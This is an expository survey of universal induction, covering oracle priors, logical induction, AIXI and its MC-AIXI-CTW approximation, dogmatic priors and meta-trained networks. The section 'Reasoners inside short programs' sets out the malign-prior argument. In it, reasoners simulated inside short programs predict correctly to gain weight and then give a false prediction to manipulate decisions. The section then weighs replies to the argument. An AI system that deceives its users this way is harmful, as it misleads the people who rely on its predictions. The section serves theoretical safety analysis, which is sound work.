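Ebtekar and colleagues address the problem of choosing a computer by changing the prior to favour programs that are easy to reach with what the learner already has, rather than programs that are simple in some absolute sense. For example, a learner with no resources must write out the whole of *Hamlet* to specify its text. A learner with a decompression program needs only a compressed copy, one with an internet connection needs only a short command that downloads the text, and one who has memorised the play needs only the title.

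This can be made precise by giving the universal computer a second input tape, called an oracle. It contains everything the learner can look up, such as its own code, the files on its disks and a snapshot of the World Wide Web. Let $q$ be the contents of this tape. The oracle version of the universal prior, $M^q(x)$, is the chance that the computer's output begins with $x$ when coin flips supply the program and the program can read $q$. A short program can find a large software library on the tape and use it, and only the library's address adds to the program's length.

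Including more text on the tape helps only if it makes useful information easier to find. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library of every possible 410-page book. A short program could print the whole library, including a book that contains tomorrow's data, but directions to that book would be about as long as the book itself.

Theorem 3 in their paper compares $M^q$ with a rival predictor whose code is $p$. Write $L$ for the total log loss on the data $x$, and $\mu_p$ for the rival's probabilities. Then

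$$L(M^q,x) - L(\mu_p,x) \le MI^q(p:x) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the reference computer, and

$$MI^q(p:x) = \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}.$$

The quantity $MI^q(p:x)$ is the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data. It measures how many bits of loss the ideal predictor would save if its tape also contained the rival's code.

The proof is short. The difference in loss on the left equals $\log_2(\mu_p(x)/M^q(x))$. A universal predictor that can read $p$ can also run it, using a fixed-length instruction to execute the code on the tape, so $M^{p,q}(x)$ is at least a constant fraction of $\mu_p(x)$. Replacing $\mu_p(x)$ with $M^{p,q}(x)$ therefore lowers the logarithm by at most a constant, and the result is $MI^q(p:x)$.

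Suppose the data are the results of 100 tosses of a fair coin, and nothing on the tape helps to predict them. $M^q$ has a loss of about 100 bits. A rival with the results written into its code has no loss, an advantage of about 100 bits, but its code also contains about 100 bits of information about the data. Another rival's code might contain a million random digits unrelated to the tosses. This code is much longer but contains almost no information about the data, so by the theorem the rival's advantage over $M^q$ is at most a small constant. An older bound, based on the length of the rival's code, would have allowed an advantage of millions of bits.

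Ebtekar and colleagues then ask whether anyone could produce a rival of the first kind without already having the information. Suppose that a program of $r$ bits reads the tape, flips coins and writes the code for a new predictor. They prove that the average of $2^{MI}$ over the coin flips is at most $2^{r+c}$, for another constant $c$. The new predictor therefore has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of having more than $r + c + 20$ bits of information about the data, so a search could find such a predictor by luck but not reliably.

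### How far the oracle answers the critics

The oracle provides a good way to choose which ideal to approximate. A learner should compare itself with a predictor that has the same information, and what information the learner has is a matter of fact. If a person has access to several programming languages, the tape can contain interpreters for all of them, and using any one language then requires only a pointer to its interpreter.

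It does not eliminate the choice of computer. The machine that reads the tape could still be the contrived one with the 1,000-bit opening. Any program that uses the tape would then be 1,000 bits longer too, and the constants in the theorem would be correspondingly large. Ebtekar and colleagues propose that people agree on a minimal reference computer, one that is accessible from physics and keeps these constants small. That seems a reasonable way to exclude the contrived machine, but it is the kind of extra argument that Sterkenburg said would be necessary. The two sides may agree more than they appear to, since Ebtekar and colleagues also insist that every learner needs a bias from outside its data.

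Their reply is weaker against the objection about approximations, because the theorem assumes unlimited computation. Suppose a rival's code contains the prime factors of a very large number, and the data list those factors. If the number is on the tape, a short program can find the factors by trying every divisor. The rival's code therefore has almost no information about the data in the theorem's sense, and $M^q$ loses only a few bits. A real learner might need longer than the age of the universe to find the factors, so the rival would predict the data much better.

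Ebtekar and colleagues accept this consequence. They remark that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The design is valuable to engineers because it saves them a search that nobody could complete. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that a general AI system can aim for something like the theorem's guarantee when it has far more computing power than the rival, and they leave the trade-off between time and data to other work. So Sterkenburg's question of which practical method to prefer remains open. The theorem does imply that a predictor can beat the ideal only with information the ideal lacks, but a predictor can beat another practical system with better information or better use of time.

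The guarantee is also specific to log loss, which lets a learner hedge by giving both outcomes a probability near one half. If the learner must instead name the next bit and we count its errors, Putnam's construction yields a sequence of 1,000 bits on which $M^q$'s best guess is wrong every time. Either a predictor that always predicts 0 or one that always predicts 1 would be right at least 500 times, although neither contains any information about the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues think such sequences would not arise naturally, because constructing one requires the uncomputable predictions of $M^q$, but they have not yet proved a bound that excludes them.

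How a learner uses its past data affects its predictions when the environment changes. Rathmanner and Hutter describe including background knowledge either as a separate input that programs can read (an oracle tape) or as earlier observations in the same sequence. They consider the two nearly equivalent in theory, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that they can lead to very different predictions. If a learner has observed a long run of zeros, the probability it assigns to the next bit being 1 approaches zero as the run grows. If the zeros are only on the oracle tape and the learner is starting a new sequence, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, however many zeros there are.

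The second learner treats each new episode as possibly different from everything before it. The theorem limits its loss in each episode separately, whereas a continuous learner might lose a lot in one episode after doing well in many others. But the limit on the second learner's total loss is multiplied by the number of episodes, so the continuous learner does better over a lifetime in which the same patterns persist. Even a designer who adopts the ideal must therefore choose how much to treat an unfamiliar environment as a fresh start.

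### Reasoners inside short programs

Another objection is that the ideal may be undesirable to use even if a learner could reach it. Paul Christiano presented this objection in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, and Mark Xu explained it further in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). "Malign" means that the prior gives substantial weight to programs whose predictions someone has chosen in order to manipulate the user.

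The universal prior gives less weight to longer programs but does not penalise running time. A short program can therefore specify simple laws of physics and a starting state, then run that universe until intelligent beings evolve in it. The program also has to specify which part of the universe to use as its output. If the inhabitants work out which part that is, they can control the output. They might also realise that people in other universes base decisions on the universal prior. The inhabitants could keep their program's weight high by predicting those people's observations correctly for a long time, then give a false prediction when an important decision depends on it.

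This matters only if such programs have at least comparable weight to the honest ones. Christiano thinks they might, because an honest program has to specify where the learner's data come from. Suppose the learner predicts the images from a camera. An honest program might need 500 bits for the laws of our universe and 300 for the camera's location in space and time, or 800 in total. The inhabitants of the simulated universe can work out which cameras are likely to influence important decisions, so their program does not have to contain the location. It might need 400 bits for their laws and 50 for a conspicuous place to read the output. If the inhabitants divide their efforts among many possible targets, that might add the equivalent of another 200 bits. The total is 650, which gives their program $2^{150}$ times the weight of the honest one.

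These numbers are invented, and the conclusion is very sensitive to them. If dividing their efforts takes 400 bits instead of 200, the total is 850 bits, and the honest program has $2^{50}$ times more weight. No observation before the first false prediction can distinguish the two programs, just as no training data can distinguish "safe" from "saferous".

Solomonoff's error bound still holds in the malign case, but it gives little protection, because the inhabitants can choose when the learner goes wrong, and the bound limits only how often. With an advantage of 150 bits, the inhabitants could make one confident false prediction, which would add about 150 bits to the learner's error and eliminate their program. Or they could give the correct answer a probability of only one half on 150 occasions. Either total is well below the bound of 800 bits.

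One reply is that the inhabitants have a much harder task than the argument suggests. They live in a computable universe, so they cannot compute the universal prior either, and they would have to guess how much weight their program has and who might be using the prior. Different civilisations would want different things, and their false predictions might partly cancel. These are good reasons to doubt any particular estimate of the inhabitants' influence, but the total could still be large, because rough guesses might be enough and the inhabitants could have an enormous amount of time.

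Someone who fully trusts the universal prior can reply that there is no error. If simulated universes that produce exactly the learner's observations hold most of the weight, the learner should believe that its data probably come from one of them. The prior is then consistent with itself, but someone still deciding whether to use it could reasonably see the same result as a reason to choose another one.

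The most practical reply is that nobody will run programs for that long. Levin's measure adds 300 bits to the complexity of a simulation that takes $2^{300}$ steps. It also penalises the running time of the intended program, which simulates our universe in full, so a time-limited learner would favour shortcuts that predict the camera's images without simulating any universe. An oracle tape might help too, because a description of the camera on the tape would let a program specify the camera's location in few bits, although programs containing reasoners can read the same tape. The original argument therefore seems to have little bearing on systems that anyone can build today. It does count against the assumption that predictions always become more trustworthy as a learner approaches the ideal, since a sufficiently large search over programs could include ones that contain reasoners with aims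 of their own.

### Logical induction

Approximation is difficult partly because a learner with limited time is uncertain about the results of calculations as well as about its observations. Solomonoff induction doesn't account for uncertainty about calculations because it assumes that every calculation is already complete. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed a standard for handling this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A computer can meet their standard.

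"Logical Induction" describes probabilities as prices in a market. For each statement, there is a share that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so a price of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of 70%. Each day, a separate process proves more theorems and the market sets new prices. A trader is a program that decides which shares to buy and sell. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of days, and its orders vary continuously with prices. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

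Suppose the market prices a statement and its negation at 0.6 each. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of 1.2 and will have to pay out exactly 1, because exactly one of the two is true, which guarantees a profit of 0.2. If the market kept making such errors, a trader could repeat the sale and become arbitrarily rich without risk. The prices of each statement and its negation must therefore approach a total of 1.

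To show that a computer can meet the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the traders into one. They list the traders, limit how much each can lose, and give later ones smaller shares of the total. Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth is. Such prices exist because the combined trader's orders change continuously with the prices. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too, and the chosen prices prevent that.

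It follows that the price of every statement converges, and that the limiting prices form a consistent set of probabilities. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the market eventually gives each one a price near 1 by the day the program lists it, even if the proofs take far longer to find. If no trader can find a pattern in a series of distant digits of pi, the market's price for "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1. The limiting prices also give every finite bit string at least a constant fraction of its probability under the universal prior, although no computer can calculate those prices.

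Putnam's argument does not contradict these results, because the criterion does not require reliable prediction on every series of statements. For example, each statement in a series could be true exactly when the market's own price for it that day is below one half. The prices approach one half, so a learner that used them as predictions would keep losing about one bit per statement. But no trader can exploit this, because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price, and a tiny change in the price can reverse whether the statement is true. So a logical inductor can predict badly forever on such a series and still meet the criterion.

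The guarantees cover only what happens eventually, without specifying the day on which the prices become good. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. It shows that a computable standard for limited reasoners is possible, but an engineer can't use it to determine which of two fast learners will do better in a new environment. Ebtekar and colleagues list a related paper by the same five researchers among the starting points for a version of accessibility that accounts for computing time.

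## MC-AIXI-CTW: an agent that learns games without being told the rules

An agent has to forecast its next observation, as a predictor does, but it also has to choose actions, which affect what it will observe. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a number called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible without being told which actions earn it.

Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent called AIXI in 2000 and set out the full theory in a 2005 book. AIXI combines Solomonoff's predictions with exhaustive planning, so no computer can run it. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Veness, Ng and colleagues replaced both parts with methods that run on an ordinary workstation. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned several small games from experience alone.

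### The AIXI formula

Let $a$ stand for actions, $o$ for observations and $r$ for rewards. In cycle $t$, looking $m$ cycles further ahead, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\bigl[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

It is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's prior with actions as an extra input. It adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that, when the universal computer $U$ runs them on the agent's actions, reproduce its whole history and then one particular future. The square bracket is the total reward in that future. Moving left, each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum picks the best action for the situation reached by then. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the first action of the best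 plan. (The weights do not add up to one, but rescaling them would not change which action is best.)

One of the test games, Tiger, shows why sums and maxima alternate. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and finding the gold gives 10. Listening gives −1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly with probability 0.85. Suppose the agent already knows all this. Opening a door at once has an expected reward of −45, and opening one after a single report has an expected reward of −6.5. Two matching reports are right with probability 0.97, which raises the expected reward of opening a door to about 6.7. The agent can therefore use a three-step plan in which it listens twice, then opens a door if the reports match and listens again if they don't. The reports match 74.5% of the time, so the plan's expected total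 reward is about 2.7, including the −1 for each of the first two steps. The plan works because the third action can depend on what the agent heard.

AIXI doesn't know the rules of its environment, so it averages over every program that fits its history. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment.

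AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff induction. For Solomonoff induction, a computer can produce a series of guesses that converges on each of its predictions. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that no such series exists for AIXI's actions, but that one does exist for the actions of an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of AIXI's.

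### A mixture of prediction trees

For the programs, Veness and colleagues substituted context tree weighting, a method from data compression. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. To use such a tree, we start at the root and branch on the last bit, then perhaps on the one before it, until we reach a leaf. Each leaf stands for one context, such as "the last two bits were 01", and keeps its own count of what followed. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in a context, it gives the next bit a probability of

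$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being 1. A new leaf therefore starts at one half, and after three zeros it gives a fourth zero a probability of 7/8.

There are five possible trees of depth two or less, and 458,330 of depth five or less. At a maximum depth of 96 bits, which Veness and colleagues used in most of their tests, the number of trees has more than $10^{28}$ digits. Each tree's prior weight is $2^{-c}$, where $c$ is the number of bits in a simple code for its shape, so larger trees generally start with less weight.

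Context tree weighting computes the mixture of all these trees exactly, with a single rule. Let $P_{\text{leaf}}(n)$ be the probability that node $n$ would have given to the bits seen in its context if it were a leaf. Then the mixture's probability at that node is

$$P(n) = \tfrac12 P_{\text{leaf}}(n) + \tfrac12 P(n0)\,P(n1),$$

where $n0$ and $n1$ are the two branches below it. The first term covers all trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers all trees that branch further. At the maximum depth only the leaf term remains, with full weight. A new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root, so a tree of depth 96 needs 97 updates.

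With a maximum depth of two, the first two bits of the sequence 01010101 serve as the initial context, which leaves six bits to predict. Three are zeros that follow a 1, and three are ones that follow a 0.

At the node for "the last bit was 1", a leaf would give the three zeros a probability of $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac56 = \tfrac5{16}$. Branching on the bit before makes no difference, because that bit was always 0 and the other branch is empty. So $P$ is 5/16 here, and by symmetry it is also 5/16 at the node for "the last bit was 0". If the root were a leaf, it would ignore the context and see a mixed bag of three zeros and three ones, with a probability of 5/1,024. The rule then gives

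$$P(\text{root}) = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5}{1024} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5}{16}\cdot\tfrac{5}{16} = \tfrac{105}{2048}.$$

The trees that branch contribute 100 parts of the 105, so their posterior weight is 20/21. They predict a 0 next with probability 7/8, and the tree that ignores context predicts it with probability 1/2. The mixture gives

$$\tfrac{20}{21}\cdot\tfrac78+\tfrac1{21}\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac67\approx 0.857.$$

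After the sixteen bits of the earlier three-program example, the same calculation assigns a probability of 0.937 to a 0 at bit 17. If the pattern breaks and only 1s follow, the tree mixture loses 4.0 bits at the break, compared with 7.0 for the three-program learner, but it recovers slowly, giving the next three 1s probabilities of about 0.33, 0.62 and 0.78. The three-program learner recovered at once because one of its hypotheses described the break. No tree of depth two can represent a change after sixteen bits, so the mixture has to learn what follows 11 from scratch.

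The trees use actions as context but predict only observations and rewards. A separate mixture of trees predicts each bit. Veness and colleagues prove that the mixture's total squared error depends on how well the best tree predicts. If the environment's rules never change and involve only a limited stretch of recent history, and the trees are deep enough, the total error grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles.

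### Planning by sampling

Exhaustive planning is also infeasible. In the Pacman game described below, the agent has four actions and up to $2^{16}$ possible observations per cycle. Planning four cycles ahead would require considering about $5\times10^{21}$ futures, even without distinguishing between rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW instead sampled 500 of them for each move.

The method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which computer Go programs also used. The agent builds a second tree, whose branches are possible futures instead of past contexts. In each simulation it starts from the present, chooses actions by a rule described below, and samples observations and rewards from the learned model. When the simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, the agent adds it and chooses the remaining actions at random. It then uses the total reward to update the average reward for every situation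 it passed through.

At each situation $h$, the rule picks the action $a$ with the highest sum of average reward so far (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and a bonus

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

where $T$ counts visits and $C$ is a constant. The bonus is large for actions that the agent has rarely tried, so simulations concentrate on promising actions without abandoning the others. With enough simulations, the averages converge to the values that exhaustive planning with the same model would give.

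### What the agent learned

In each test, the agent first learned while choosing many of its actions at random, with the random share shrinking over time. Veness and colleagues then switched off random exploration and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows how much experience and simulation the agent needed to reach optimal or near-optimal play.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Average reward per cycle |
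|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

Some of these scores are hard to interpret without knowing the best possible score. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. The scissors rounds average zero, and on average one round in four is a certain win, so the strategy scores 0.25 per round. The agent matched this, so it had apparently learned to accept a loss that set up a win.

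In Tiger, the agent averaged 1.12 per cycle. Waiting to open a door until one has two more reports than the other averages about 1.08, so the agent's score is as good as one could expect, allowing for luck. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the second player can average at most 1/18, or about 0.056, against an opponent who plays the optimal strategy. The agent reached this level, but only after five million cycles. In TicTacToe, it faced a random opponent and had to learn from penalties that it could not use an occupied square. Its average of 0.60 is not far below the maximum of 0.67, since a win gives a reward of 2 and takes at least three moves.

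The agent did as well as or better than two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game where Veness and colleagues could compare them. To test how much the tree search contributed, the researchers replaced it with a simpler planner that tries each first action and then acts at random. The score in Extended Tiger fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In that game, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting but must stand up to open a door, so it must plan several steps ahead. In most of the other games the simpler planner did about as well, which suggests that success there depended mainly on the learned model.

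The hardest test was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent could sense the walls around it, ghosts and food in its direct line of sight, and whether food was near enough to smell, but it could not see the whole maze. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. The agent's short memory is a likely reason for the erratic behaviour. Each Pacman cycle takes 26 bits to record, so a context of 96 bits covers fewer than four cycles, which may all look the same in an empty corridor.

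### Regularities that the trees cannot express

A tree of depth 96 cannot represent any rule that depends on an event more than 96 bits back. It also cannot count beyond its context, so a door that opens on every thousandth cycle appears to the agent to open at random unless recent observations indicate when it will open.

Other rules fit into a tree but make it enormous. A very short program can express the rule "the next bit copies the bit twenty places back", for example. But a suffix tree tests the most recent bits first, so it has to branch on all nineteen bits in between, which makes about a million leaves. Each leaf learns separately, and seeing the rule hold in half a million contexts does not fully establish it for the rest. A tree therefore treats many contexts as unfamiliar, even though Solomonoff induction would recognise them as cases of the same rule. Veness and colleagues acknowledge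 that their agent would need prohibitive amounts of experience where only a large tree predicts well, and that it could not realistically cope with images or sound from the real world.

The agent is also slow to adapt when a rule changes. If a leaf has recorded 1,000 zeros and the environment switches to ones, the leaf must record 1,000 ones before its probability for a 1 reaches one half. None of the experiments tested this, because the agent always learned and played in the same game. They show that the agent can learn an unknown environment from scratch, but not that it can apply what it has learned to a different one.

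Much of the research on AIXI is theoretical, but some later work has tested it in practice. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) described the MC-AIXI-CTW tests as the only earlier non-trivial experiments on AIXI. Aslanides and his colleagues implemented AIXI and several variants in small grid worlds with hidden reward dispensers. Even there, they had to restrict the hypotheses severely, because a 6-by-6 grid with two kinds of tile allows about 70 billion layouts. One agent knew the layout and was uncertain only about where the dispensers were.

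*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general goals. In 2026, *From AGI to ASI* still describes algorithms that approximate AIXI as impractical. Brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to keep steadily improving their general performance.

### Beliefs that an agent never tests

Acting makes induction harder because the agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly, but it may never learn what other behaviour would have earned. A predictor eventually gets enough data to outweigh a bad choice of prior or reference computer, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice can affect an agent's behaviour forever.

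Suppose that an agent has two buttons. A pays 0.2 per cycle and B would pay 1, the highest possible reward. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments, and let $\pi$ be the policy "always press A". Leike and Hutter's construction adds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever after. They call the following mixture the dogmatic prior:

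$$\xi' = \tfrac12\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

The mixture of $\nu$ and $\xi$ still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as a universal prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\nu$ has a share of 100/101, or about 99%, and $\xi$ has about 1%.

While the agent presses A, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything that happens, so Bayes' rule leaves their shares at 99% and 1%, even after a million cycles. Pressing B has an expected value of at most 0.0099 per cycle, because the expected reward is zero under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, which has only a 1% share. This is far less than the 0.2 from pressing A, so the agent never presses B and never learns that $\nu$ is wrong about it. It would try B only if it expected almost no reward from A.

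The agent correctly expects 0.2 in every cycle, but this accuracy is no evidence that it is right about the actions it avoids. Those actions remain unfamiliar because it doesn't choose them.

A predictor with an equally biased prior would lose at most about 7 bits more in total than one with the ordinary prior, but the agent loses 0.8 of a reward in every cycle without end. Leike and Hutter give another case, in which an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it settle for getting every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. (An agent that looks only one cycle ahead escapes, because no later punishment can deter it.)

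These results also undermine the use of AIXI as a measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed scoring an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, which gives AIXI the highest score. But Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal prior puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI that plans with one prior can also score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another.

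Leike and Hutter consider the computers behind dogmatic priors unnatural, but a less extreme prior doesn't remove the problem entirely. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails to approach the best possible performance in some computable environments. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to start collecting them before it knows much, so its initial biases can survive.

### What exploration costs

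The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would by following its plans, and MC-AIXI-CTW did this with random actions. In theory, Bayesian planning already accounts for the value of information, but only if the agent plans far enough ahead to use that information, and planning that far took too much computation.

More careful methods choose what to explore. In one of them, Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts as if it were true for a while, then draws again. Suppose the agent with two buttons has only two hypotheses left, "B ends all rewards" with probability 100/101 and "B gives a reward of 1" with probability 1/101. It would need about 101 draws on average to get the second hypothesis, and would then press B and find out which is true.

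BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, normally acts like AIXI but switches to gathering information whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount. This threshold gradually falls to zero. In the example, pressing B would settle the question and reduce the agent's uncertainty by about 0.08 bits on average, so the agent would press B once the threshold fell below 0.08 bits or so. Knowledge-seeking agents go further and treat information as their only reward.

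Thompson sampling and BayesExp both have a guarantee that AIXI lacks. In the long run, the average gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one shrinks to zero. But the gap is measured from the agent's current position, so an agent can satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap. If pressing B really does end all rewards, an agent that has pressed it gets 0, and so would the best possible agent in the same position, which makes the gap zero. Leike and Hutter also point out that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. By the agent's own estimate, pressing B replaces a safe 0.2 with an expected value of about 0.01.

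An agent cannot tell a dogmatic fear from a justified one if it has never tested either. Someone who has never walked off a cliff has no personal experience of the result, but is still right to avoid it. Its data cannot show which untested beliefs are worth testing, so the agent has to rely on its prior or on another source, such as a person it can ask.

Mathematicians usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. Leike proves that under such an assumption, the total reward that Thompson sampling loses compared with the best policy grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per cycle approaches zero. Veness and colleagues likewise limit their argument about long-run performance to environments without irreversible mistakes. Mistakes in their games are recoverable, since a player who opens the tiger's door loses 100 points and plays on, and Pacman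 starts again after a ghost catches it. Random exploration therefore did the agent no lasting harm, and its success is weak evidence of how it would perform where one wrong action is final.

### Agents inside their environment

AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, at least approximately, and no such environment can contain AIXI itself. So none of its hypotheses exactly describes a world that includes AIXI, or one where its opponent is a second AIXI. This is misspecification, so the theorem that predictions converge no longer applies. MC-AIXI-CTW runs on a computer, but it has a similar problem with a copy of itself, because the copy learns from its entire history and a tree can use only the last 96 bits.

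Game theorists say that a learner's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some weight to how the other players actually behave. This is hard to arrange when every player is learning about the others, because a class of hypotheses large enough to describe the players tends to require players that are even more complex. Leike's thesis solves the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The oracle may answer at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. It makes it possible to define a large class of environments that includes agents reasoning about that same class. Leike shows that players who use Thompson sampling over this class come close to a Nash equilibrium, so no player could gain much by changing strategy alone.

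These players still treat their own actions as outside the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Each hypothesis its agents consider describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent therefore predicts its own actions along with its observations, and what it learns about itself can change what it expects of others.

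The prisoner's dilemma with an identical twin shows the difference. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent will defect if it treats its choice as independent of its twin's, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the twin does. An agent that models both players may instead conclude that the twin will make the same choice as it does with some probability $p$. Cooperating then has an expected reward of $3p$ and defecting has $5-4p$, so cooperating is better if $p$ is above 5/7, as it is for exact copies, where $p$ is 1.

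Meulemans and colleagues show that a preference for short programs already favours such expectations. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. They prove that, under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. With reflective oracles, the prior also contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true universe nonzero probability, so the agents come to predict one another consistently.

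Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether the twin's likely choice is a good reason to cooperate. Critics object that the agent's choice does not cause the twin's, so defecting would still bring a higher reward in any given round. Meulemans and colleagues side with those who count the correlation as a reason. They also see a practical parallel in agents built on language models, which predict both actions and observations and may well meet other copies of the same model.

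The main convergence result guarantees that each agent eventually acts almost optimally given its own beliefs about the universe. In this equilibrium, an agent's beliefs can still be wrong about actions it never takes, which is also a weakness of AIXI's predictions.

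## Neural networks trained on the output of random programs

Context tree weighting can compute its mixture exactly because its hypotheses are simple trees. For richer hypotheses, a neural network can learn to imitate the mixture by training to predict each next symbol in sequences generated from many different sources. This doesn't require writing the hypotheses or Bayes' rule into the network.

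### Why log loss leads to a mixture

Suppose one bent coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%. For each training sequence, we pick one of the coins at random, toss it repeatedly and show the network the results without revealing which coin it was. Half of the sequences start with heads, so the network minimises its log loss on the first toss by giving heads a probability of one half. Of the sequences that start with heads, nine in ten come from the first coin, so 82% of them continue with heads (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Of the sequences that start with two heads, 89% continue with a third. A network that has learned these frequencies makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who starts with equal weights on the two coins.

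The general argument is just as short. Let $w_\nu$ be the chance that we pick source $\nu$ for a training sequence, and let $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ be the mixture. The expected log loss of a predictor $\rho$ on the training sequences is

$$\mathbf{E}_{x\sim\xi}\bigl[-\log_2\rho(x)\bigr] = H(\xi) + D(\xi\,\|\,\rho), \qquad D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)=\mathbf{E}_{x\sim\xi}\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}.$$

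The entropy $H(\xi)$ is the loss of the mixture, which training cannot reduce. The relative entropy $D$ is the extra loss from predicting with $\rho$ instead. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $\rho$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions. Reducing the loss therefore moves the network towards the mixture, and the frequencies of the sources in training become its prior.

Researchers call this meta-training, because the network learns how to learn a new source. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) describes the trained network as an "amortized" Bayesian predictor, meaning that the heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later prediction requires little computation. After training, the network adapts to each new source by in-context learning.

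The argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture, that training finds it, and that the data are unlimited. With a finite training set, the predictor with the lowest training loss reproduces the frequencies in that set, so its predictions are undetermined after any history that never occurred there. A real network's predictions after such a history depend on its inductive bias.

In simple cases, networks predict almost as well as the mixture. Genewein and colleagues review an experiment in which networks predicted tosses of coins whose bias changed at hidden times. Over 256 tosses, the trained networks' total loss was only about a hundredth of a bit higher than the exact Bayesian algorithm's, and the networks quickly revised their estimates after each change. But networks trained on one pattern of changes predicted less well on another, just as the exact algorithm for the first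 pattern did. A network that learns to imitate a mixture also inherits its prior, including any mistakes in it.

### Sampling from a prior that nobody can compute

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Solomonoff's prior. No computer can calculate $M(x)$, but a universal computer can sample from $M$ by running on random bits and recording what it prints. The predictions of a sufficiently powerful network trained on enough of these samples would approach those of Solomonoff induction.

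In practice, a program can be arbitrarily long, run forever or print forever. The researchers therefore limited programs to $L$ bits, running time to $s$ steps and output to $n$ symbols. For strings $x$ of up to $n$ symbols, this gives a time-bounded universal prior:

$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{\substack{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\\ \text{output of } p \text{ within } s \text{ steps begins with } x}}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

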